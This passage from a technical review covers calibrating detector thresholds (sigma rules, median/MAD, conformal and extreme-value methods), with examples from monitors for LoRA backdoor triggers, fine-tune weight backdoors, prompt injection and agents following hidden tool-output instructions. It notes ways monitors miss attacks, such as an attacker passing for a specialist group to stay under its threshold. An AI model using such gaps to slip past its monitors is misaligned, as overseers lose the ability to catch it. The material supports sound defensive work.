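Aamir and Bin Adil ran into a similar problem when searching for attention heads that predict when a model will give in. They reused a mean-plus-two-standard-deviations test from an earlier stage that scanned a few dozen layers. A head's AUROC had to exceed both that cutoff, computed from the head's own results with shuffled labels, and a second cutoff that no head in the model reached in 95% of the shuffles. The second cutoff should normally be stricter, because it accounts for hundreds of chances to get a lucky result.

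In Qwen2.5-7B, the best head had an AUROC of 0.840, which was above the whole-model cutoff of 0.821 but below the head's own cutoff of 0.924. A head's own cutoff should not be higher than the whole-model cutoff, but it was for 150 of the model's 784 heads. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also failed at this stage only because of the sigma rule.

A normal distribution fits the best head's shuffled results poorly. If those results averaged 0.5, as chance would suggest, a cutoff of 0.924 implies a standard deviation of 0.212. Normal scores with that spread would exceed 0.821 in 6.5% of shuffles, but at most 5% of shuffles produced a value that high in any head. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend dropping the sigma rule from such scans and keeping the cutoff for the whole model.

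The signal that the rule rejected was unlikely to be chance, since shuffled labels rarely matched it. Some of it may still reflect the wording of the prompts, because 57% of the first-layer heads in the same model also passed their own cutoffs, and those heads come too early in the computation to show whether the model will give in.

### Repairs

The most common fix is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed scores. A few outliers barely affect the median or the MAD, so this largely solves the problem of inflated thresholds.

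Using the median and MAD instead can make false alarms more common. Extreme scores raise σ and therefore the threshold, which prevents some of the false alarms that a heavy tail would cause, but they have little effect on the MAD. For the t-distribution in the first table, a threshold at the median plus three rescaled MADs has a false-positive rate of 2.1%. That is three times the rate at the mean plus three standard deviations, and about 16 times the rate for normally distributed scores.

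In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) test a monitor that looks for backdoor triggers in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. They used 40 ordinary prompts to set its threshold at the median plus 4.45 MADs, which equals the mean plus three standard deviations when scores are normal. The monitor caught 98.5% of the prompts that contained triggers, but it also rejected 3.41% of 12,475 clean prompts, about 25 times the rate expected for normal scores. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.2% to 7.3%.

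Sampling noise in the median and MAD would raise the average rate to only about 0.5% if the scores were normal. Another likely cause is that Obidov and colleagues also used the same 40 prompts to choose which parts of the adapter to monitor, keeping the 5% whose readings varied least. Some of those parts probably looked stable by luck, so their readings would vary more on new prompts. Heavy tails and differences between the calibration and test prompts may also have contributed, and the published results don't separate these causes.

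Clipping extreme values is another option, but it can remove signal along with noise. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tested clipping on seven detectors of machine-written text, with thresholds recalibrated for a 5% false-positive rate. On text from one model, clipping lowered the detection rates of four detectors by 9 to 19 percentage points and changed those of the other three by less than one point.

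A log or logit transform works if it makes the scores normal, which the operator has to check. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a classifier of user prompts, gave 2,000 benign prompts a median probability of 0.0003 and a mean of 0.0021. The mean is seven times the median, so the scores aren't normal, and their logarithms aren't either. Given that mean and median, normal logarithms would put 1% of benign prompts above about 0.03, but the actual 99th percentile was 0.0087 and the highest score was 0.027. A log-scale sigma rule fitted to that mean and median would set the threshold much too high.

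When pooling causes the problem, the best fix is to fit μ and σ separately for each kind of traffic. In the earlier example, 99% of benign scores had a standard deviation of 1 and the rest had a standard deviation of 5. Separate three-sigma thresholds, at 3 and 15, give both groups the intended false alarm rate of 0.135%. However, an attacker who passes for a specialist can then score up to 15 without raising an alarm. Each item also has to be assigned to the right group, and each group needs its own calibration data.

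Rescaling each group can have the same effect as fitting it separately. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) scans the weights of fine-tuned models for backdoors. Its original statistic falsely flagged two of six clean models, both of which had been trained at an unusually low learning rate. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the scan still detected every backdoored model in that run. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a true rate of 39% would still produce no false alarms in six models about 5% of the time.

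Fitting a separate mean and standard deviation to each group doesn't make the scores within a group normal. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses a separate five-sigma threshold for each shipping context, on the assumption that its scores are roughly normal. If they were exactly normal, about one in 3.5 million benign items would cause a false alarm. But the scores are squared errors, which are usually skewed, so k = 5 is better understood as a tuning choice than as a way to set the false alarm rate.

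Some recent monitors use standard deviations only to put different measurements on a common scale, and set the alarm threshold another way. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) standardises the readings from each layer of a language model, combines them into one score, and calibrates the threshold by leaving out one calibration item at a time. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), which detects instructions hidden in the documents a model reads, uses a quantile of the benign scores, on the grounds that those scores are too heavy tailed for a fixed margin. *TMT* (2026), a backdoor monitor for models that control robots, adds one MAD to the 99th percentile of benign scores. The extra margin can only reduce false alarms, but how much it reduces them depends on the tail.

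## What do quantile and conformal thresholds guarantee?

An empirical quantile and a conformal threshold are both calibration scores at a chosen rank, so their false-positive rates (FPRs) don't depend on the shape of the score distribution. Heavy tails can't distort these rates as they distort the sigma rule's. If the calibration items and future benign items are exchangeable, a conformal threshold keeps the FPR within budget on average over possible calibration sets. To be confident that the FPR is within budget for the particular calibration set in use, an operator needs independent items and a stricter rank.

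### The empirical quantile

The empirical quantile is the lowest threshold exceeded by at most a fraction alpha of the calibration scores. With 1,000 scores and an alpha of 1%, ten scores may exceed the threshold, so it is the 11th largest score.

That threshold is slightly too low. By the rank argument below, a threshold at the r-th largest of n scores has an average FPR of r / (n + 1) on new benign items, which here is 11/1,001, or 1.10%. With only 100 scores, the threshold is the second largest and the average FPR is 2/101, or 1.98%, nearly twice the budget.

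Berlin counts scores at or above the threshold, which reverses the bias. The naive choice for 1,000 scores is then the tenth largest, and the average FPR is 10/1,001, just under the 1% budget. The two conventions differ by one rank, which rarely matters in a large sample. For a 0.1% budget and 50,000 benign scores, Berlin puts the relative error from this kind of bias at about 0.6% and the error from sampling noise at about 28%.

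Because of this noise, a plain quantile often misses its target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 benign items. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the FPR on the sample within 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR within 5%. Estimating the FPR by cross-validation didn't help.

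### The rank argument

A conformal threshold removes the bias by counting the new item along with the calibration items. Recall that, with exchangeable scores and no ties, the next benign item's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the r-th largest calibration score exactly when it is among the r largest of all n + 1 scores, and the chance of that is r / (n + 1). To stay within alpha, the operator takes the largest rank that fits:

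r = alpha × (n + 1), rounded down.

For n = 999 and alpha = 1%, r is 10. If r rounds down to zero, the threshold is infinite and the detector never fires.

Statisticians often express the same rule as a conformal p-value. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define it as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

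The detector fires when p is at most alpha. If four of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. Without ties, p is the new item's rank, counted from the highest score, divided by n + 1, so a benign item gets a p-value of alpha or less with probability at most alpha. The p-value is not the probability that the item is benign.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new item itself, so p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), however extreme the score. The guarantee is also fairly tight, since without ties the average FPR is less than 1/(n + 1) below the budget.

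The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so the tail doesn't affect the average FPR. A threshold set at the tenth largest of 999 scores has an average FPR of 1% whether the scores are normal or follow a power law with infinite variance. The tail still affects how high the threshold is, and therefore how many attacks score above it.

The guarantee breaks if the operator uses the same calibration set to choose a detector and to set its threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* includes this point as an exercise. If the operator keeps the detector that gave the calibration items the lowest scores, those scores are probably somewhat lower than the ones it would give similar new items, so its threshold will tend to be too low.

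### One calibration set

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but an operator has only one. If that set contains too few high scores, the threshold will be too low for every request until the next calibration. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that a guarantee that holds on average across many researchers with different data sets may not satisfy a particular researcher.

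If the scores are independent and have no ties, and the threshold is the r-th largest of n calibration scores, the true FPR varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution. Its mean is r / (n + 1), and its standard deviation is roughly the mean divided by √r. With r = 10 and n = 999, the mean is 1%, but the middle 90% of calibration sets give true FPRs from 0.54% to 1.57%. Larger samples narrow this range slowly. Bates and colleagues note that even with 1,600 calibration items, a threshold set for a 1% FPR could easily have a true FPR above 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, the probability of this is about 3%.

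A counting argument gives the chance of going over budget. Let q be the score that exactly a fraction alpha of all benign items exceed. The r-th largest calibration score is below q, and so flags too many benign items, exactly when fewer than r calibration scores exceed q. The number that exceed q follows a binomial distribution, so

P(true FPR > alpha) = P(Binomial(n, alpha) ≤ r − 1).

The table applies this to 999 calibration items and a 1% budget.

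| Threshold | Average FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10th largest score | 1.0% | 45.9% |
| 6th largest | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 5th largest | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Largest | 0.1% | 0.004% |

Setting the threshold at the 10th largest calibration score keeps the average FPR within budget, but nearly half of all calibration sets produce a threshold that exceeds it. To be 95% confident of staying within budget, the operator has to use the 5th largest score, which gives an average FPR of only half the budget. A larger calibration set lets the operator use more of the budget at the same confidence. With 9,999 items, the 84th largest score gives 95% confidence with an average FPR of 0.84%.

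Tong and colleagues turned this calculation into a general procedure. The operator chooses delta, the acceptable chance that the true FPR exceeds its limit, and sets the threshold at the lowest calibration score that keeps the chance within delta. This high-probability guarantee held in their simulation, where at least 95% of the resulting thresholds kept the true FPR within 5%.

The binomial count above assumes that calibration items are independent. A thousand prompts from ten users may give little more information about the tail than ten prompts would, and the count would then be badly wrong. Gao therefore treats repeated attempts at the same agent task as one calibration item.

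Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compared the two kinds of guarantee. Their probe reads the activations of a model that controls a robot and predicts when the robot is about to fail. They ran the experiment 14 times, dividing the tasks differently each time. On familiar tasks, a conformal threshold met its FPR target in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the target, which is about what one should expect from a guarantee that holds on average.

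Their alternative, a high-probability method known as Learn-then-Test, met its targets in every run where it returned a threshold, but it returned one in only 7 to 10 of the 14 runs at each target. Its task was harder because it also had to certify that the probe would catch a minimum share of failures in time, which requires labelled failures as well as successful runs. It may therefore have failed to return a threshold in some runs for reasons unrelated to false alarms.

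These bounds apply to one budget fixed in advance. An operator who sets several tiers, or looks at the whole curve before choosing, needs a bound that holds at every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues construct one by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration items and a delta of 10%, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

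### How many benign items are enough?

The strictest threshold that the calibration data can supply is the largest benign score. It is over budget only if no calibration score falls in the top alpha of the benign distribution, and the chance of that is (1 − alpha)^n. Requiring this to be at most delta gives the smallest sample that supports any finite threshold:

n ≥ log(delta) / log(1 − alpha).

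An average guarantee needs fewer items, since it requires only that alpha × (n + 1) be at least 1, while measuring an FPR takes far more. By Berlin's planning rule, estimating an FPR of p to within a fraction w of its value takes about 4 / (w²p) benign items. This comes from setting the half-width of the usual 95% interval for a proportion, 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), equal to w × p, ignoring the factor 1 − p, and solving for n.

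| Budget | Smallest n, average guarantee | Smallest n, 95% confidence | n to estimate the FPR to within a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1,280 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 64,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 640,000 |

The last column is easier to remember as a number of false alarms. Whatever the FPR budget, estimating the FPR to within 25% of its true value takes about 64 benign items above the threshold, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 400.

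A sample of the minimum size gives a valid threshold but usually a poor one. With 299 items and a 1% budget, the average FPR is 0.33%, so two-thirds of the budget goes unused. If the tail is heavy, the threshold, which is the largest score in the sample, also varies widely from sample to sample. For standard normal scores, it lies between 2.3 and 3.6 in the middle 90% of samples. For the power law P(S > s) = s^(−2), it lies between 10 and 76. The FPR guarantee is the same for both distributions, but under the power law, an attack that scores 20 would set off the alarm with only about half of calibration sets.

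In Gao's experiments, the 69 benign items for the high-stakes monitor were enough for a 5% budget at 95% confidence, but only with the largest benign score as the threshold, which helps to explain the monitor's low realised FPR. Gao's test on web tasks had only 23 independent benign tasks, and even a 10% budget requires 29, so the procedure set no threshold. An infinite threshold would have produced no false alarms, which a careless writer could have reported as a success.

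Operators with too little data for their budget can collect more, accept a looser budget, or use extreme value theory to extrapolate.

### Controlling other kinds of error

The rank argument extends from false alarms to other losses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, let each calibration item have a loss L(t) that depends on the threshold t and is never more than some maximum B. The operator takes the lowest t for which

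(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha.

B is the largest possible loss, and the rule uses it in place of the loss on the new item, which the operator can't yet know. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, B is 1 and the rule gives the ordinary conformal threshold. An operator could instead define the loss as the share of a benign user's messages that the detector blocks, so that blocking a whole conversation counts for more than blocking one message.

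This works because a threshold chosen with the new item's true loss in place of B would be no higher than the actual one, and by exchangeability its expected loss on the new item would be at most alpha. As long as raising the threshold never increases the loss, the actual threshold's expected loss is also at most alpha.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the proviso that the loss never rises as the threshold goes up, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. The share of a session's alarms that are false can violate this proviso, because it rises if a higher threshold removes the true alarms first. One repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one, but this is useful only when the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires stability,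 which roughly means that adding one item to the data should barely change the performance of the resulting threshold.

Like the basic conformal guarantee, this one holds only on average. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of missing at most 10% of tumour pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many splits.

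*HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, extends the high-probability rule of Tong and colleagues to several ordered classes, with a separate budget and confidence level for each. A service that grades items by severity could use it to limit how often the detector puts a severe item in a milder class, but it would need labelled examples of the more severe classes.

An operator may care more about precision than about the FPR. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure takes a batch of p-values and sets a cutoff meant to limit the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues proved that it works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. When harm is rare, though, the procedure needs a large calibration set. To raise 100 alarms among a million requests with a 10% limit on false ones, it needs p-values of 0.00001 or less, and a conformal p-value can't get that low with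 fewer than 99,999 calibration items.

Other ways of pooling p-values can fail because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, for example, combines many p-values into one test of whether anything in a batch is unusual. Bates and colleagues calculated that, in a large sample with three times as many new items as calibration items, this test would raise a false alarm 20.5% of the time when set to a 5% false alarm rate.

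### Ties and coarse scores

Tied scores don't break the conformal guarantee as long as the detector fires only on scores strictly above the threshold. The p-value counts every tied calibration score as higher than the new one, so ties can only lower the FPR. An earlier version of Gao's code also fired on scores equal to the threshold. Correcting this changed no decisions because no test score equaled a threshold, but with coarse scores it could have changed many.

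Bista and colleagues measured how much coarse scores matter on their email corpus. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for the task and prompted two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for a probability. BERT's scores took 1,176 distinct values, Claude's took 11 and GPT-4o's took 10.

They set conformal thresholds on 2,000 legitimate emails. For comparison, they used a separate validation set to set thresholds on the raw scores, the scores after isotonic regression, and the scores after temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant. The budget was 1%. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones, most of which were spam rather than phishing.

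| Scorer | Method | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Raw threshold or temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Raw threshold, temperature scaling or isotonic regression | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Raw threshold, temperature scaling or isotonic regression | 1.5% | 88.7% |
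| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Only the conformal thresholds stayed within budget for all three scorers. For each model, Claude and GPT-4o, the other methods all gave the same results. The scores took only a handful of values, and rescaling them doesn't change their order, so each of these methods put the threshold between the same two values.

Sampling noise probably doesn't explain Claude's 4.0% FPR. If at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails had raised an alarm, the FPR on similar test emails should have been no more than about 1.6%. Ties are a likelier cause. When several percent of legitimate emails share the score at the 99th percentile, a detector that fires at or above that score flags all of them, while one that fires only above it flags none. If that happened, a raw threshold that fired only on scores above it would have done about as well as the conformal one.

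Claude had only 11 possible scores, so raising its false positive rate (FPR) budget from 1% to 5% left its FPR at 0.8% and its detection rate at 87.5%. At a 0.1% budget, Claude's detection rate fell to 4.0%, while BERT's was 96.8%.

Bista and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4o. The first was to average several answers generated with some randomness. One random answer per email gave 33 distinct scores and a conformal detection rate of 28.5%, while averaging three gave 105 distinct scores and a rate of 73.2%. The FPR was about 0.5% in both cases. Averaging improves the scores themselves but requires three times as many answers from the model.

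The second remedy broke ties at random, so that the detector flagged just enough of a tied group to use up the budget. GPT-4o's detection rate rose to 80.0% with an average FPR of 1.1%, but for 17.2% of the test emails the decision depended on the random draw. An analyst would find it awkward to explain why the detector flagged only one of two emails with the same score. A sender could also keep resending a message until it got through.

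They also varied the size of BERT's calibration set. The average FPR was 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate emails, which is sensible for a 1% FPR limit but too few for a much lower one.

Finally, they calibrated on legitimate email from one source and tested on another. BERT's FPR on the SpamAssassin collection was 2.1% after calibration on emails from the company Enron, compared with 1.1% after calibration on SpamAssassin itself. GPT-4o's FPR on the Enron emails rose from 0.1% to 1.7% when it was calibrated on SpamAssassin instead of Enron. Claude's FPRs didn't change, probably because it gave so few distinct scores that the threshold didn't move.

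If no event differs in probability by more than ε between the calibration and deployment distributions, the average FPR is at most alpha + ε. If alpha is 1%, an ε of 2% allows an average FPR of 3%. Weighted and adaptive conformal calibration can correct for some changes in traffic.

### A point on an unchanged ranking

Conformal calibration picks a threshold on a detector's existing ranking of items, so it doesn't make the detector any better at telling harmful items from benign ones. Anyone with labelled test data could pick the same threshold by hand. Bista and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that the operator has to choose a threshold before those labels exist, and that legitimate calibration data are enough to do so.

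The reply is correct, but it supports the plain empirical quantile almost as well, because that method also needs only benign data and its threshold is never more than one rank away from the conformal one. The practical advantages of the conformal method are that its average error is known, it handles ties correctly, and it sets no threshold when the sample is too small. For a large sample with fine-grained scores, moving to a high-probability rank matters much more than moving from a plain quantile to a conformal one.

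The objection also helps interpret a result from Bista and colleagues. They report that with BERT, in a simulated inbox where 2% of email was unwanted, conformal calibration cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. A 1% FPR limit would have allowed 98, so the raw threshold already met it. The reduction came from a stricter threshold, which the operator could have obtained with any method by choosing a lower target FPR.

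A threshold can keep the false positive rate (FPR) within budget and still detect too little to be useful. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% FPR budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out. Bista and colleagues would likewise reject GPT-4o's single deterministic score for use at a 1% FPR because its detection rate is 56.4%. Berlin separates false positive control from detection by calibrating every candidate detector to the same FPR and then comparing their detection rates.

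### Groups within the traffic

The guarantee also applies to the average FPR over all benign traffic. If 90% of benign requests have an FPR of 0.5% and the other 10% have an FPR of 5.5%, the overall rate is 1%. This meets a 1% budget even though the smaller group gets 11 times as many false alarms per request.

If the operator can name the groups in advance, the remedy in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* is to set a separate conformal threshold for each one, using only that group's items. Each group then needs its own minimum sample. For 20 languages, a 1% budget and 95% confidence in each threshold, the minimum is 299 benign items per language, or 5,980 in total. To be 95% confident that all 20 thresholds are within budget at once, the operator can divide delta by 20, which raises the minimum to 597 items per language, or 11,940 in total. Gao makes no claims about separate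 types of agent task because several had too few examples.

A guarantee on the FPR for a group of inputs can't be extended to each input in the group. A deterministic detector either always fires on a given benign prompt or never does, so its FPR on that prompt is either 0 or 100%. A user whose ordinary work produces prompts that trigger the detector will get repeated false alarms, however carefully the operator has calibrated the threshold.

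## Can extreme value theory set a threshold beyond the calibration data?

Yes, but the threshold is an estimate, without a guarantee comparable to the conformal one. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the highest benign scores and extends it past the largest. If the tail keeps the same shape beyond that point, the operator gets a usable threshold for a false-positive rate (FPR) budget that the calibration set is too small to support directly. If the shape changes, the actual FPR can be many times the budget, and the operator may not be able to tell from the calibration data.

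An operator needs a threshold beyond the calibration data when the false positive budget is below about 1/n, where n is the number of calibration items. With 10,000 calibration items and a budget of 0.001%, the operator wants the score that one benign item in 100,000 exceeds. The calibration set contains 0.1 such items on average. The conformal threshold is infinite, and using the largest calibration score instead gives an average false positive rate of 0.01%, ten times the budget.

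### From the theorem to a threshold

The usual method, peaks over threshold, relies on a theorem that James Pickands, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan proved in the mid-1970s. It concerns the excesses, which are the amounts by which scores exceed a high cutoff u. For most common distributions, the excesses have nearly the same type of distribution once u is high enough, whatever the rest of the scores look like. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the formal version. Under mild conditions there is a positive scale s(u) such that, as u rises towards the highest possible score,

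P((S − u) / s(u) > x, given S > u) → (1 + γx)^(−1/γ) for every x > 0.

The limit is the generalized Pareto distribution, with the shape parameter γ from earlier sections. When γ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x). When γ is negative, it reaches zero at x = −1/γ, so the scores have an upper limit. The theorem doesn't cover scores that take only a few distinct values, such as the 11 that Claude Sonnet 4 gave for phishing emails.

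Extrapolation is possible because the generalized Pareto distribution reproduces itself. If it describes the excesses over u, it also describes the excesses over any higher cutoff v, with the same γ and a scale of s + γ(v − u). The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff u, and count the N calibration scores above it.
2. Fit γ and the scale s to the N excesses, usually by maximum likelihood.
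3. Estimate the chance that a benign score exceeds a threshold z as (N/n) × (1 + γ(z − u)/s)^(−1/γ).
4. Set this equal to the target FPR, q, and solve for z.

The solution is

z = u + (s/γ) × [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1],

or z = u + s × log(N/(qn)) when γ is 0.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 benign scores exceed a cutoff of 4, and the fitted scale is 0.8. The table shows the thresholds for three budgets and four values of γ. The last column gives the actual FPR of the 0.001% threshold if the true γ is 0.25.

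| Fitted γ | Threshold for 0.1% | Threshold for 0.01% | Threshold for 0.001% | Actual FPR of the 0.001% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 0.028% |
| 0.15 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 0.0047% |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 22.2 | 0.001% |
| 0.35 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 0.00016% |

γ makes little difference at a budget of 0.1%, which the data can support directly, but it matters more than anything else at 0.001%. With 200 excesses and a true γ of 0.25, the standard error of the estimate is 1.25/√200, or about 0.09. About a quarter of calibration sets would therefore give an estimate below 0.15 or above 0.35.

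The errors in γ and s partly cancel, because samples that give a high γ tend to give a low s. Even allowing for this, the standard error of the 0.001% threshold is about 7. Moving the threshold by one standard error changes the FPR by a factor of roughly 3.6 at this budget, about 2 at 0.01% and 1.3 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, an ordinary order statistic does almost as well as the fitted curve. The standard deviation of the FPR across calibration sets is about 32% of its average for the order statistic and 26% for the curve.

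A larger sample would make the estimate of γ more precise, but it soon makes extrapolation unnecessary. Reducing the standard error of γ to 0.02 requires about 3,900 excesses, or 195,000 calibration items if 2% of them exceed the cutoff. A conformal threshold for a 0.001% budget requires only 99,999 calibration items.

### Errors that more data above the cutoff won't fix

These calculations assume that the generalized Pareto distribution is exact above u. The theorem describes only a limit, and the statistical theory requires N to grow while N/n shrinks to zero, so any real cutoff also introduces an approximation error.

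For some distributions this error is modest. The true γ of a normal distribution is 0, but Belzile and Davison note that the excesses approach an exponential distribution so slowly that, for practical purposes, γ is negative. Matching the mean and variance of a standard normal's excesses above its 98th percentile gives a γ of about −0.11. The resulting threshold for an FPR of 0.001% is 4.17 instead of 4.26, which makes the actual FPR about 1.5 times the budget, even with unlimited data. Using the true γ of 0 would be worse, giving a threshold of about 4.85 and an FPR about one-sixteenth of the budget.

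Pooled traffic can cause much larger errors. In the earlier example, 99% of benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 5. If the cutoff is the 98th percentile, about five-sixths of the excesses come from the ordinary traffic, but nearly all scores above 5 come from the other 1%. Fitting a single curve by L-moments, a standard alternative to maximum likelihood, gives γ of about 0.5, although the true value is 0. The resulting threshold for a 0.1% budget is too low and gives an FPR of about 0.15%. For a 0.001% budget, the threshold is about 43 when 15.5 would have been enough, so the detector misses every attack that scores between 15.5 and 43.

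No method can bound the error of extrapolating beyond a finite calibration set without further assumptions about the distribution, as Pasche, Lam and Engelke point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025). Suppose that two in every 100,000 benign items come from an odd source and score far above everything else. A calibration set of 10,000 benign items has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The operator then can't tell from the data how high to set the threshold, and if those items score above it, the FPR is at least 0.002%, twice a budget of 0.001%.

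In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) discuss monitors of physical systems. They rightly treat a threshold set with extreme value theory as a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm rate, and want it validated for the choice of cutoff, dependence, quality of fit, parameter uncertainty and shift.

### Choosing the cutoff

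As with the Hill estimator, using too many scores biases the fit and using too few makes it noisy. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose the cutoff. They say a fit needs at least about 20 excesses, and they reject the common rule of using a fixed percentage of the data, because the percentage should fall as the sample grows. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same theory to keep a classifier's missed positives extremely rare. It notes that a suitable number of excesses exists in theory but isn't straightforward to choose in practice.

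In the pooled example, a cutoff above 5 would leave almost entirely unusual traffic, which the operator needs to model. But 10,000 calibration items would contain only about 16 scores that high.

An operator who refits at several cutoffs should compare the resulting thresholds as well as the values of γ. On 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, Belzile and Davison found that the maximum likelihood estimates of γ varied considerably with the cutoff, but the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant. Extrapolations based on the Hill estimator rose steadily as the fits included more data. A stable threshold is only weak evidence about scores beyond the sample, because all the fits share the same largest observations.

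### Saturated scores and repeated prompts

When scores lie between 0 and 1 and many of the highest are clustered just below 1, as Zhou found for Mistral-Nemo, the fit tends towards a γ of −1, which corresponds to a uniform distribution ending at the highest observed score. The formula then puts the threshold just below that score, however small the budget, so it no longer extrapolates beyond the calibration data.

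Fitting on the logit scale avoids this, but the operator should save the logits before the classifier converts them to probabilities, because the conversion rounds all large logits to a probability of exactly 1. This happens above about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and above about 6 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. If more than a fraction q of benign items round to 1, a detector that fires only above its threshold cannot use the full budget on the probability scale, and it will never fire if the threshold is 1.

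As with the high-probability bounds, dependence makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 200 excesses in the example came from 20 users who each sent nearly the same prompt ten times, the standard error of γ would be about 0.28 instead of 0.09. The original method kept only the highest score, or peak, in each cluster of nearby excesses, hence its name. A detector that raises alarms per conversation can do the equivalent by keeping one score per conversation and counting conversations in both N and n.

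### Confidence limits and conformal hybrids

An operator who wants some protection from estimation error can use the upper end of a confidence interval as the threshold, instead of the best estimate. Pasche and colleagues compare three ways of calculating one:

- The delta method adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. In the example, the 95% interval for the 0.001% threshold runs from about 9 to 36. The lower end is implausible, since about five of the 10,000 calibration scores should already exceed 9.
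- The bootstrap refits the curve to many random resamples of the data and takes percentiles of the resulting thresholds.
- The profile likelihood finds, for each candidate threshold, the best-fitting curve that would produce it, and keeps the candidates whose fit is not much worse than the best overall. The interval can be lopsided, as the uncertainty is, and usually has the highest upper end.

They then use such an interval to combine conformal calibration with extreme value theory. The operator splits the budget α into α₁ and α₂, then finds an interval that contains, with confidence 1 − α₂, the score that a fraction α₁ of benign items exceed. The upper end of this interval is the threshold. A new benign item can raise a false alarm only if the interval missed that score or the item exceeded it. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most α₁ + α₂, so the average FPR is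 within budget.

This argument is rigorous, but it depends on the confidence interval having its stated coverage. The interval comes from the generalized Pareto fit, so that coverage is as hard to check as the extrapolation. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and subject to assumptions.

The required confidence level is also extreme. If a 0.001% budget is split equally, the operator needs a 99.9995% interval for the score that 0.0005% of items exceed. Even with the delta method, this raises the threshold in the example from 22 to about 70, which could greatly reduce detection. If the guarantee only has to hold with 95% probability (a delta of 5%), a one-sided 95% limit on the original 0.001% threshold is enough. The delta method estimates that limit at about 33, although this estimate is also only as reliable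 as the fit.

Pasche and colleagues tested the hybrid in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration items and budgets from 0.1% to 0.001%. They predicted an upper limit for a quantity, and an outcome above that limit corresponds to a false alarm. With heavy-tailed data, the plain generalized Pareto estimate allowed too many such outcomes when the calibration set was small or the budget was very strict. The profile-likelihood version met every target when the prediction model was exact, and narrowly missed one when the model was a neural network. The bootstrap and delta versions narrowly missed their targets at the smallest budgets. With normally distributed data, all three versions were stricter than necessary.

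The profile likelihood also failed numerically in up to 85% of runs with 1,000 calibration items and the smallest budget, compared with at most 2% for about 3,200 items and none for 10,000. In the worst case, the curve was fitted to only 50 excesses. Pasche and colleagues recommend changing the cutoff slightly when the method fails, and using the bootstrap if that doesn't work.

### SPOT

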